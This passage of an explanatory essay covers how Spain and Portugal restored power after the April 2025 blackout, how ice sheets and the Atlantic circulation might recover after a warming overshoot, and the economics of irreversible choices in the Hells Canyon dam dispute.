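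The plant then energises nearby lines and supplies some customers, forming an island, a small grid that runs on its own. Islands are fragile because generation has to match demand from second to second. If operators connect a whole town to one small plant, the generator slows down and disconnects, so they connect customers in blocks and wait for more generation before adding the next block. To join two islands, they first have to match the voltages, the frequencies and the timing of the cycles. A live line from a neighbouring country makes this easier, because a large grid steadies whatever operators attach to it.

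Spain and Portugal restored power in opposite orders, according to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Spain first used its links to France and Morocco, then added black starts. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and later received support through its links to Spain.

French power reached northern Spain at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. The first Spanish customers got power back at 13:07 through a transformer at Irún that supplied 31 MW, about 0.1 per cent of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain had lost (Power Peak Digest, *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025*, 2025). Morocco began sending power at 13:04, but the connection failed at 14:34 and engineers had to restart the southern island. By 14:46, all the Spanish nuclear plants had a secure outside supply for their auxiliary equipment, which they needed because reactors require cooling even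 after they shut down. The first thermal generating unit joined the grid at 15:14.

The Spanish restart relied on three main islands. Those in Catalonia and the Basque Country depended on France, and the one in the south on Morocco. Between 17:49 and 19:53, operators connected these islands to each other and to islands in the Duero region and central Spain. They could then move power across most of the country, but they still had to bring plants back one at a time. The number of thermal units running rose from 13 at 21:20 to 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09.

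Black starts contributed less than planned. Engineers built some islands around hydroelectric plants in the north, but Power Magazine reports failed attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. The Spanish government found that several plants required to black-start could not do so stably, and joined only when voltage arrived from elsewhere. Solar panels added to the difficulty because, when operators energised a line with many panels on it, the panels could begin generating at an uncontrolled rate, and a small island could absorb little of the surplus.

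In Portugal, the grid operator asked for black starts at the Castelo do Bode and Tapada do Outeiro plants at 12:35 and 12:43, according to the trade magazine PAC World. The first chronology from ENTSO-E (2025) puts the two successful starts at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. At 18:36 operators energised a line from Spain with voltage that had come from France, which sped up the Portuguese restart.

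### Intact lines and a dead network

For most of that afternoon, the lines between Spanish cities were intact but carried no power, much like the model networks of Sanhedrai and colleagues that stayed inactive after the researchers restored their links. Their 2022 paper in *Nature Physics* divides revival into two steps, first rebuilding the structure and then reigniting it by driving one or more nodes back to activity. The Iberian grid needed very little rebuilding, because protective devices had disconnected equipment before it could burn out. Nearly all the work was reignition, with the black-start plants and border substations serving as the driven nodes.

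The comparison also helps to explain the failed islands. An area that failed to black-start locally but restarted with power from the next zone resembles the dense model network, which restarted only when the researchers forced the chosen node hard enough.

But the model does not describe electricity. Its active nodes mostly support their neighbours, so extra links tend to help. On a grid, a newly connected neighbour may be a town that consumes more than the island can generate, and connecting it can shut the island down. Although more connections make a running grid easier to sustain, adding them too early can make a restart harder. The model's reignition threshold therefore can't be used to estimate how many black-start plants Spain needs.

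### When supply counts as restored

Published durations for the Iberian blackout vary. Power Magazine gives up to 16 hours for parts of Spain, while the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the last supplies returned after around 17 hours. Durations measured to other milestones range from half an hour to 26 hours.

| What had returned | Time | Hours since the collapse |
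|---|---|---|
| First customers in Spain | 13:07 | 0.6 |
| First stable black-start island in Portugal | 16:11 | 3.6 |
| About half of Spanish demand | 22:30 or 23:32 | 10 or 11 |
| Portuguese transmission grid | 00:22 | 11.8 |
| Spanish transmission grid | about 04:00 | 15.5 |
| 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand | 07:00 | 18.5 |
| All Spanish demand, by the official count | 14:36 | 26 |

The two times for half of the demand both come from the Spanish government, which does not reconcile them. The gap between 04:00 and 07:00 is easier to explain. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that every substation on its transmission grid was live by 04:00, but a live substation can supply the next block of customers only once there is enough generation for them and a distribution company connects them. An engineer at the grid operator could therefore consider the system recovered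 at 04:00 while some households still had no power.

### Measuring the loss and the recovery

A single restoration time also hides what happened before it. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, proposed a measure for earthquakes that takes the whole episode into account. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of normal. If the disaster strikes at t₀ and the service is fully restored at t₁, the loss is:

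R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

On a graph, R is the area between normal service and actual service. It grows as the failure gets deeper or lasts longer, so a larger R is worse.

Suppose two countries lose all their power and both restore it fully in 16 hours. The first restores supply at a steady rate from the start, so it loses ½ × 16 × 100, or 800 percentage-point-hours. The second has no supply for 8 hours and then restores it steadily over the next 8. It loses 8 × 100 in the first half and ½ × 8 × 100 in the second, or 1,200 in total. If both countries had Spain's demand at the moment of the collapse, held constant, customers in the second would go without about 100 gigawatt-hours more electricity than those in the first.

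Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2012), in *Generic metrics and quantitative approaches for system resilience as a function of time*, measure progress instead. Their ratio at time t is the amount recovered so far divided by the amount lost:

(F(t) − F_d) / (F₀ − F_d)

Here F is the system's performance, F₀ is its level before the disruption, and F_d is its level in the disrupted state. The ratio is 0 before any recovery and 1 when performance is back to its original level. The table applies both measures to the two invented countries.

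| Hours since collapse | Steady restart: ratio | Steady restart: loss so far | Delayed restart: ratio | Delayed restart: loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 350 | 0 | 400 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 600 | 0 | 800 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 750 | 0.50 | 1,100 |
| 16 | 1 | 800 | 1 | 1,200 |

At hour 16 both countries have a ratio of 1, although one has lost 50 per cent more than the other. The ratio also does not reflect the size of the failure. A grid that has restored half of what it lost scores 0.5, whether it lost 2 per cent of its supply or all of it. The ratio is therefore more useful for managing a recovery, which requires knowing how much is left to do, than for comparing disasters.

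For Spain we can only estimate the loss. If supply rose linearly from zero to 50 per cent at 22:30, then linearly to 99.95 per cent at 07:00, the loss comes to about 960 percentage-point-hours. If the halfway point was 23:32 instead, it comes to about 1,010. Real restoration was less smooth, and demand changes between noon and midnight, so both figures are rough. Both suggest that the restart was slightly slower in its first half than in its second.

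Measured by the integral, any permanent loss of supply, however slight, eventually outweighs any temporary one. A grid that permanently lost 1 per cent of its supply would reach 960 percentage-point-hours in 40 days. After that, it would rank as worse than the Iberian blackout, and its total would keep rising. The integral may be a poor guide to harm, however, because it treats a hundred hours at 99 per cent of supply as equal to one hour at zero. A shortage of 1 per cent might mean that a few factories take turns to close, while a total blackout stops a ventilator at home once its battery is empty.

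### Recoverability as an ability

Both formulas describe how one recovery went, whereas formal definitions of recoverability describe what a system can do. These definitions differ in what they include in the system.

The US Navy's survivability policy divides a warship's survivability into three parts. Susceptibility is how likely the ship is to be hit, vulnerability is how much damage a hit does, and recoverability is how well the ship and its crew can then contain the damage, prevent sinking and restore the ship's ability to carry out its mission. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for the quality of software and computer systems, defines recoverability as the degree to which a system can recover the affected data and re-establish its desired state after an interruption or failure.

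The naval definition explicitly includes the crew, so a ship with excellent pumps has poor recoverability if its sailors have never used them. It also assumes that the damage may still be spreading, because a fire or a flooded compartment can sink a ship that survived the explosion. The software standard concerns the product and includes recovering its data, so a program that restarts with an empty database has not recovered, even if it runs perfectly. Neither definition sets a deadline, so designers have to add one, and they would choose different deadlines for a bank and a photo library.

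A power grid fits the naval definition better. The Iberian restart depended on people, including control-room staff who decided which islands to join and crews who drove out to substations. However, the software standard's phrase "desired state" suits the outcome. From 30 April, the Spanish operator ran the grid under stricter security standards than before, so the grid did not return to quite the same state it was in before the blackout.

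A grid may also lack recovery capabilities that it has on paper. Several Spanish plants were legally obliged to black-start but could not, and nobody had to find this out before the April 2025 blackout. Power Magazine reports that the expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least once every three years, as well as joint exercises for grid operators, distribution companies and power producers. A country that adopts these voluntary recommendations will know more about its structural recoverability than one that relies on what it learned from the blackout.

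### When the means of restarting fail

Grid operators need telephones and data links to restart a grid, and these need electricity. In the April 2025 blackout, the grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and generators failed. Some distributors also could not operate substations remotely, even after the voltage had returned, and had to send crews. The Spanish government found that communication problems between control centres and those crews also caused delays.

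Backup batteries keep this dependence from blocking the restart for as long as they last. Suppose a country has 100 substations to restart, and its crews can restart 10 an hour with working telephones but only 2 an hour without. The telephones run on batteries until every substation is live. If the batteries last 12 hours, the crews finish in 10 hours. If the batteries last only 6 hours, the crews restart 60 substations in that time and need another 20 hours for the other 40, so the outage lasts 26 hours. If the crews could restart none without telephones, those 40 substations would stay dark until someone brought in power or equipment from outside.

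The panel recommended that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks. That minimum would have lasted until 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand was back, but not until the last distribution companies finished, more than 24 hours after the collapse. Operators would need it most in a slow restart, but in one that took three days it would run out long before the end.

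Interdependence also makes the initial failure worse. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) models two networks in which each node needs a partner in the other, as a power station needs a control computer and the computer needs power. A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected core until about three quarters of its nodes have failed. When two such networks depend on each other, both lose their cores abruptly once about 39 per cent of the nodes in one have failed. Real telephone exchanges have batteries and real power stations can run for a while without instructions, so the model exaggerates how much the two depend on each other, though less so as the batteries run down.

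Damaged equipment would delay restoration far more than poor communications did. The largest transformers can weigh over 200 tonnes and are usually built to order, which may take more than a year. If a storm, an attack or a war destroyed enough of them to cut a country's supply by 10 per cent for one year, the loss would be 87,600 percentage-point-hours, about ninety times the Iberian figure. Spare transformers shorten the wait only if they match the voltage of the damaged ones and crews can transport them. Black-start plants would be little help, because they can energise an undamaged line but cannot replace the transformers that connect it to customers.

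A restart also uses up supplies that a working grid normally helps to replace. Diesel generators keep reactors cool and control rooms lit until their tanks are empty, and the pumps that refill fuel lorries often run on electricity. Gas-fired plants need pressure in their pipelines. Few people know how to synchronise two islands, and after several days they need sleep, food and a way to get to work. Spain completed its restart before any of these constraints became decisive.

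### How much the neighbours did

The rest of the European grid stayed intact throughout, and Spain had a live line from abroad eleven minutes after the blackout. Its three main electrical islands all grew from foreign connections, and Morocco continued to supply power until 02:18 the next morning. Some Spanish black-start plants failed, but this did limited harm because the plants could join an island that France or Morocco was already keeping stable.

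Portugal provides the only evidence of a national restart without power from a neighbouring grid, and that evidence is limited. Its operators had no stable island until 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and they worked alone for less than two and a half hours after that. The connection with Spain then sped up the rest of the restoration. We cannot tell how long Portugal would have needed without it, or whether its two islands would have kept running overnight.

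The Iberian engineers had intact equipment, full fuel tanks, mild spring weather and a live connection to France, and they still needed most of a day to restore power. If the whole continental grid had collapsed, no country could have started with power from a neighbour, as Spain did, and each would have depended on its own black-start plants. A global disaster could also remove the foreign factories that make transformers and the tankers that bring fuel. Rebuilding under those conditions is a much larger task than restarting an intact grid.

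## Ice sheets and ocean currents after a temporary overshoot in warming

Much of the carbon dioxide that warms the planet stays in the air for centuries, whereas the excess voltage that brought down the Iberian grid disappeared as soon as the grid collapsed. Recovery from climate damage therefore depends on whether ice sheets and ocean currents would return to their earlier state if the temperature fell, and on whether anyone could make it fall. Climate scientists call it an overshoot when warming passes a limit and later drops back below it. Nobody can test an overshoot on the real planet first, so most of the evidence comes from computer models.

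### Two definitions from the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its Fifth Assessment, defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took, a definition that Buhr and colleagues also quote. Its Sixth Assessment instead compares recovery time with the timescale of interest.

Suppose an ice sheet takes 5,000 years to melt and, after the climate has cooled again, 6,000 years to regrow. Under the older definition, the loss is not irreversible, because regrowth does not take much longer than melting. Under the newer one, it is irreversible if the timescale of interest is 500 years. Conversely, if an ocean current collapses in 50 years and recovers in 400, the change is irreversible under the older definition, but not under the newer one if the timescale of interest is 1,000 years.

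Under the older definition, the loss would become irreversible if stronger warming melted the same ice sheet in 1,000 years, even though regrowth would take as long as before. The newer definition avoids this oddity, but neither definition specifies the temperature during the recovery. That temperature matters a great deal because an ice sheet may regrow completely if the world cools but may never regrow if the world stays warm.

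### Greenland and the height of its ice

The surface of the Greenland ice sheet is cold partly because it is high. When the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts more ice. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with two independent models. In one model, the air warms by 6 °C for every kilometre of descent, so an ice surface that drops 500 metres becomes 3 °C warmer even if the global climate does not change. Melting snow and ice also reflect less sunlight, which causes further melting. The bedrock counteracts this melting by slowly rising as the ice above it gets lighter, which lifts the remaining ice back into colder air.

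The feedback between height and melting also makes it harder for a lost ice sheet to return, because new snow has to survive the summer on low, warm ground. The ice may therefore show the same hysteresis as the murky lake, and start to regrow only at a lower temperature than the one at which it melted.

Bochow and colleagues used two ice-sheet models to simulate Greenland warming steadily from 2000 to 2100, by up to 7 °C in summer, equivalent to about 6.4 °C of global warming above the pre-industrial level. They then simulated cooling to various final temperatures over 100 to 10,000 years, and ran the models for another 100,000 years. Without the cooling, the ice sheet collapsed abruptly above about 1.7 °C of global warming in one model and 2.3 °C in the other. But when global warming fell to 1.5 °C or less by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models however high the peak had been, because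 it takes thousands of years to melt. Its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below one metre.

The damage is greater when the temperature takes longer to come back down. The table shows results for a final temperature 0.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, which was the average for 1980 to 2000 and is well below today's.

| Time taken to cool after 2100 | Greatest rise in sea level from Greenland |
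|---|---|
| Less than 500 years | About 0.5 metres |
| 1,000 years | Up to about 1.25 metres |
| 10,000 years | Up to about 7 metres, with all the ice gone |

In all these simulations the ice sheet eventually grew back to about its present size, so its loss was reversible. People on the coast could still face several metres of extra sea level for thousands of years, and the ice growing back would not restore any city the sea had forced them to abandon.

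The two models give different results for warmer final temperatures. In the model with the higher threshold, the ice always regrew to its normal size for the final temperature. In the other, an ice sheet that had melted completely did not fully regrow if the final temperature was within about half a degree below the threshold. The Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5 °C lies in that range, so in this model it would preserve the existing ice sheet but not fully restore it after a complete loss. Bochow and colleagues call for a comparison of more models, and warn that the safe range would shrink if the Arctic warmed faster than they assumed.

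### Antarctic ice below sea level

Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on bedrock below sea level, and in many places the bed slopes down towards the interior. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float. If warm seawater melts the ice there, the line retreats down the slope to where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the line retreats further. Glaciologists call this the marine ice sheet instability. Floating ice shelves can hold the ice back, and rising bedrock can slow the retreat.

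In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) looked for the temperatures at which Antarctica loses and regains its ice. They warmed a model ice sheet by 1 °C every 10,000 years until the ice had gone, then cooled the bare continent at the same rate. They also paused at each full degree until the ice stopped changing. Such slow warming is unrealistic, but it keeps the ice close to equilibrium, which makes the thresholds easier to find.

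In the simulations, part of West Antarctica's ice collapsed at around 2 °C of warming, which raised the sea level by more than two metres. Between 6 and 9 °C, the Antarctic ice sheet lost more than 70 per cent of its volume, mainly through the same height feedback as in Greenland, and above 10 °C almost no ice was left. When the climate cooled again, the grounding lines in West Antarctica did not return to their present positions until the temperature was at least 1 °C below its pre-industrial level.

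Part of the difference between the two paths came from slow regrowth rather than hysteresis. When the slow cooling reached the pre-industrial temperature, the ice sheet was still short of its starting volume by more than 8 metres of sea-level equivalent. When the researchers held the temperature there, the ice sheet regained nearly all of its original volume, although less of the ice was in West Antarctica. Garbe and colleagues suggest that today's ice sheet may be left over from the last ice age, when the world was 3 or 4 °C colder. If so, the pre-industrial climate was cold enough to maintain the ice sheet's present shape but not to produce it.

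The figure of 1 °C below the pre-industrial level does not necessarily apply to an overshoot, because Garbe and colleagues began their cooling with no ice, whereas a few centuries at 2.5 °C would leave most of Antarctica covered. A partly damaged ice sheet might need less cooling than a destroyed one, but they did not test this. The threshold near 2 °C is also uncertain, because it shifted considerably when they changed the model's resolution and parameters.

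### Salt in the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. It depends partly on the salt it carries, because salty water is denser and sinks more readily once it has cooled. If the circulation weakens, less salt reaches the north, less water sinks there and the circulation weakens further. Warming, rain and melting ice can all start this loop by making the northern surface water less dense.

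The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different rates. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) was still running after 1,750 years and 5.5 °C of warming. At 2.5 ppm a year, close to the recent real rate of 2.6, the circulation collapsed at about 2 °C of warming, and at 5 ppm a year it collapsed at almost the same temperature. Slow warming gave the deep water time to become lighter along with the surface water, which could therefore still sink, whereas fast warming made the surface water lighter first and the sinking stopped.

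If this is right, no single temperature marks the limit for the Atlantic circulation. However, the result depends on a correction to the model. The unmodified model makes the circulation too stable, so van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic metres of fresh water per second to the North Atlantic. In the same model, the circulation collapses without any warming at about 0.5 million, so it was already near its limit when the experiments began. When they added only 0.18 million, the circulation recovered under an intermediate emissions scenario that had caused a collapse at 0.45 million. They argue that the real circulation is probably closer to collapse than unmodified models suggest, but nobody knows how much closer.

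The experiment also did not show that a collapse would be permanent. Van Westen and colleagues kept greenhouse gases constant from 2100 to 2500 in their emissions scenarios, and they say the circulation might recover after that. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic* (2025) tested reversal directly in another climate model, with a very large flow of meltwater from Greenland. The circulation gradually strengthened when the researchers removed the meltwater, even though the world stayed very warm, and it also recovered when they lowered the carbon dioxide. Recovery took a century or more, so under the IPCC's newer definition the weakening could still be irreversible for a fishing port or a farm planning thirty years ahead.

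*Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026) uses a global ocean model to examine the boundary between recovery and collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. At this boundary, the effects of heating, cooling and fresh water on surface density nearly cancel out in the regions that supply the deep water. If the surface water becomes slightly lighter, fresh water accumulates and the circulation collapses, but if it becomes slightly denser, the circulation recovers. Measuring the exchange of heat and fresh water at the surface could therefore help detect the start of a collapse. Direct measurements of the circulation do not yet cover enough years to show a significant trend, according to *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025).

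### How far and for how long

The Greenland experiments suggest that a slow system can spend a short time beyond its threshold without tipping. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) calculated how short that time must be in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Just past a threshold of the kind in the lake equation, the old resting state no longer exists, but the forces there still almost balance, so the system drifts away slowly. The time it takes to leave is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount by which the threshold is exceeded. The largest tolerable excess is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above the threshold.

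For the climate, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, write the condition for a safe overshoot as:

χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the final temperature. The ratio χ is how far the peak temperature rises above the threshold, divided by how far the final temperature lies below it.

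A hypothetical ice cap has a threshold of 2 °C and a τ of 50 years, and warming eventually settles at 1.5 °C, which is 0.5 °C below the threshold. If the overshoot lasts 200 years, 16τ²/t² is 1, so the ice cap can tolerate warming of up to 0.5 °C above the threshold.

| Years above the threshold | Tolerable excess | Highest safe temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 400 | 0.125 °C | 2.125 °C |
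| 800 | 0.03 °C | 2.03 °C |

Each doubling of the time cuts the tolerable excess to a quarter. A system that responds half as fast, with a τ of 100 years, could tolerate four times the excess over the same period. Scientists can estimate τ from autocorrelation, which ecologists also use to detect slowing recovery in lakes.

A smaller overshoot can thus be more dangerous than a larger one if it lasts longer. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues simulated overshoots in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation with a threshold of 4 °C. When warming reached 5 °C and took about 3,500 years in all to settle at 1.5 °C, the circulation collapsed. When warming reached 6 °C but settled at 1.5 °C within 1,150 years, the circulation weakened sharply and then recovered.

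The best path also depends on which system we want to save. The same paper compares an ice cap, which responds slowly but has a low threshold, with the Amazon forest, which responds quickly but has a higher one. Warming that peaked at 3.5 °C and returned to 1.5 °C after 350 years destroyed only the ice cap, while a peak of 5 °C with a return after 120 years destroyed only the forest. In the models, the forest and the Indian monsoon could withstand only years or decades above their thresholds.

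The rule assumes a small overshoot in which the temperature rises and falls smoothly. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that larger overshoots follow a different power law. Random disturbances can also tip a system that never crosses its threshold, and one system's response can affect another. In the simple model of *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026), a collapsing Atlantic circulation briefly drops below the strength at which it later settles. The Amazon's survival then depends on how strongly it is linked to the circulation and how long the dip lasts.

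A more basic objection applies to the Atlantic result, because Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues chose the circulation's threshold in advance, from published estimates, and assumed that the flow of fresh water rises in step with warming. In their model the circulation survives 6 °C of warming for centuries, while in van Westen and colleagues' model it collapses at 2 °C if carbon dioxide rises at about today's rate. The inverse-square rule describes how long a system can stay beyond a known threshold, so it can't show that an overshoot is safe if the rise itself is fast enough to cause a collapse. The rule is more credible for Greenland, where detailed ice-sheet models also show that a quick return to lower temperatures prevents most of the ice loss.

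### Bringing the temperature down

In all these experiments, the researchers lowered the temperature or the carbon dioxide by changing an input to the model. The results show how the ice and the ocean would respond if the world cooled, but not whether people could cool it. To do that, people would have to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and then remove some of what is already there, for example by planting forests or capturing the gas and storing it underground.

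To lower the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by 100 ppm over 200 years, governments would have to reduce the amount by about 4 billion tonnes every year, since one part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes. They would have to remove more than that to offset any remaining emissions and the release of some of the carbon dioxide that the oceans and land had absorbed earlier. Whether Greenland's ice is recoverable may therefore depend on society's ability to remove carbon dioxide as well as on how the ice behaves.

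Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such removal. Bochow and colleagues write that it could allow temperature goals to be met in the long run despite an overshoot. A press release about their study on Presseportal calls the findings a sign of hope and adds that the countermeasures can be less extreme if warming only slightly exceeds the Paris targets. Peter Cox, who co-wrote the 2021 overshoot paper, told Mongabay that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change" (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects*, 2021). On this view, people who believe that crossing a threshold makes disaster certain may give up too early.

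In the same article, another scientist, Lade, worried that readers would take the results to mean that climate action could wait a century or more. Buhr and colleagues also cite research that urges cutting emissions instead of relying on removal, because there is no robust evidence that people can reverse the global climate.

The inverse-square rule strengthens the case against relying on removal. Suppose a government plans for 200 years above the threshold of the invented ice cap and accepts a peak of 2.5 °C. If removal is slower than promised and the overshoot lasts 400 years, the highest safe peak was 2.125 °C, and temperatures may already have exceeded it before anyone notices the delay. If the government instead cuts emissions early and removal proves easier than expected, it has only spent more than it needed to. Cox's point still holds once a threshold has been crossed, because a faster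 return can then only help. The evidence supports developing removal while cutting emissions, but gives little support to delaying cuts because removal might work later.

Schwinger and colleagues, in a 2022 definition that Buhr and colleagues reproduce, assess reversibility by comparing the world after an overshoot with one that had the same total net emissions but no overshoot. So even if removal works and a change is reversible in this sense, both worlds may still be much warmer than before industrialisation.

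### Irreversible as a warning

Some of the disagreement about overshoot comes from using "irreversible" as a warning. Of the articles that Buhr and colleagues screened, 319 used the word or its opposite only in passing. About 65 per cent of these did not specify its meaning, and 38 per cent contained a warning. A reader may conclude that nothing can be done, when the scientist meant that the ice would take a long time to return. Buhr and colleagues also mention doubts about whether frightening people changes their behaviour or government policy.

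"Irreversible" is a fair description of the loss of West Antarctic ice in Garbe and colleagues' model, since returning to the pre-industrial temperature did not restore the ice sheet's present extent. For Greenland's loss in the simulations that ended at 0.5 °C, the word needs the qualifier "for the next few thousand years". It is unclear whether the word applies to a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, because modelling has not established whether a collapse would last. Models also differ on when it would happen.

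## Whether to dam a canyon when the decision cannot be undone

A single licence can be enough to flood a canyon, whereas climate change results from billions of separate decisions. In the 1960s, American power companies wanted to build another dam on the Snake River in Hells Canyon, between Idaho and Oregon. Economists who studied the plan asked how to compare two options when choosing one permanently rules out the other. Others later applied similar reasoning to climate change and catastrophic risk.

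### The dispute over the Snake River

The Idaho Power Company had held a licence for three dams in the area since 1955, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Four private utilities then proposed another dam downstream, High Mountain Sheep, with a reservoir more than 50 miles long. The Federal Power Commission licensed it in 1964, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *The Human Story*. The Department of the Interior had a rival plan for the same site and challenged the decision in court. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether any dam there would serve the public interest.

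The ruling gave John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, a chance to apply a new idea. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) recounts that a book Krutilla co-wrote in 1958 had treated the beauty of wilderness as outside economics. By 1967 he was arguing that if people value an untouched canyon, its loss is a cost of the dam like any other. He presented this argument to the commission in 1969.

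Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, turned the argument into a model. A fixed area of land consists of a preserved part P and a developed part D, and a planner maximises:

∫ e^(−ρt) [B_P(P, t) + B_D(D, t) − I(t)] dt

Here B_P and B_D are the yearly benefits of the preserved and developed land, I is spending on development, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight. The amount of development, D, grows in proportion to I, which cannot be negative, so D can never fall. The planner should therefore sometimes refuse a project whose current benefits exceed its costs, because she would soon want to undo it and could not. If the ideal amount of development falls steadily over time, she should build at once or not at all.

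Krutilla and his colleagues expected the benefit of damming Hells Canyon to fall over time. They measured that benefit by how much a hydroelectric dam would save compared with the cheapest other source of the same power. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) reports that the cost of power from thermal plants had been falling by about 4.5 per cent a year for two decades, so the dam would save less as newer plants replaced old ones. But no technology could produce more canyons, and a larger and richer population would want to visit the existing one.

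Allowing for cheaper thermal power cut the gross value of the dam's electricity by only 5 to 10 per cent, but it halved the net value because the dam had only a small cost advantage to begin with. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the dam was worth $13.8 million. Each $1 of first-year benefit from the canyon was worth $172 at the growth rate the economists assumed, so the canyon needed a first-year benefit of about $80,000 to match the dam. They estimated this benefit at $895,000, nearly half of it from 84,000 visitor days on the river at $5 each. A conventional comparison would have favoured building, because the dam's benefits averaged $2.9 million a year against the canyon's $895,000.

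The result depends heavily on growth in the canyon's value. If its benefits had stayed at $895,000 a year for ever, they would have been worth about $9.9 million, less than the dam. Steady growth of about 2.4 per cent a year would have closed the gap. Fisher and colleagues assumed much faster growth, with demand for visits rising by 10 per cent a year and willingness to pay by 5 per cent, which multiplies the benefits about eighteenfold in the 20 years before the canyon reaches its visitor capacity. The case for preservation therefore holds with much slower growth, but not with none. However, Krutilla and Cicchetti did not put a dollar value on several losses the dam would cause, including some of the damage to fish, because the canyon already came out ahead without them.

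The model treats the loss of the canyon as permanent, but its conclusion does not require that. Fisher and colleagues point out that developed land might slowly return to the wild. Such a recovery would have little effect on the conclusion if people's preferences shifted towards wilderness faster than the land recovered.

Congress ended the dispute in December 1975. *Public Law 94-199* (1975) created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the commission from licensing any new dam inside it, but let existing dams keep operating.

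### What waiting for news is worth

Krutilla and his colleagues calculated as if they knew how the canyon's value would grow. Nobody knows how much future generations will care about a canyon, but people may have a better idea in twenty years. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, independently that year, showed that the chance of learning more is itself a reason to hold back from building the dam.

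Suppose a dam would yield 5 now and 60 later. If the canyon stays wild, it will be worth either 0 or 100 later, with equal probability. Building now gives 65, and never building gives 50 on average, so a planner who considers only these two choices builds. But she can also wait until she learns what the canyon is worth. If it is worth 0, she builds and gets 60. If it is worth 100, she leaves it wild. Waiting therefore gives 80 on average, 15 more than building now.

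If she waited but ignored the news, she would build later, because the dam's 60 is more than the canyon's average of 50. So 60 of the 80 comes from waiting alone, and the other 20 comes from being able to act on the news. Economists call this 20 the quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If D and C are the later values of the dam and the canyon, and E stands for the average over what might happen, then:

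quasi-option value = E[max(D, C)] − max(E[D], E[C])

The formula compares choosing after the news with choosing before it. The result is never negative, because someone who receives news can always ignore it. The result also does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the planner in the example cares only about averages.

Under other conditions, the same planner should build at once.

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
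|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 80 | Wait |
| No news ever arrives | 65 | 60 | Build |
| The dam yields 25 now instead of 5 | 85 | 80 | Build |
| Removing the dam restores the canyon fully and at no cost | 85 | 80 | Build |
| The chance to build expires today | 65 | 50 | Build |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the planner can learn something, delay does not sacrifice too much benefit, and building is harder to undo than not building. In the example, she should give up at most 20 of immediate benefit to wait, which is the quasi-option value. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) derives a similar rule for business investment: a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

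The information also has to be reliable enough to change the decision. Suppose a survey of the canyon's value is right 80 per cent of the time. A favourable result then raises the canyon's expected value to 80, waiting has an expected value of 70, and the quasi-option value falls to 10. If the survey is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the canyon's expected value to 60, no more than the dam's. The planner has no reason to act on such a survey, so it is worth nothing to her.

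*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, a measure from investment theory of the net value of preserving the canyon when learning is possible. In the example, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 15, the difference in value between waiting and building now. Adding the quasi-option value of 20 to it would count much of the same benefit twice.

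### When better information justifies doing less now

The irreversibility effect is the rule that people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step when they may learn more later. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. But many decisions are about how much to do, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing case need to change when a planner can choose any level of development.

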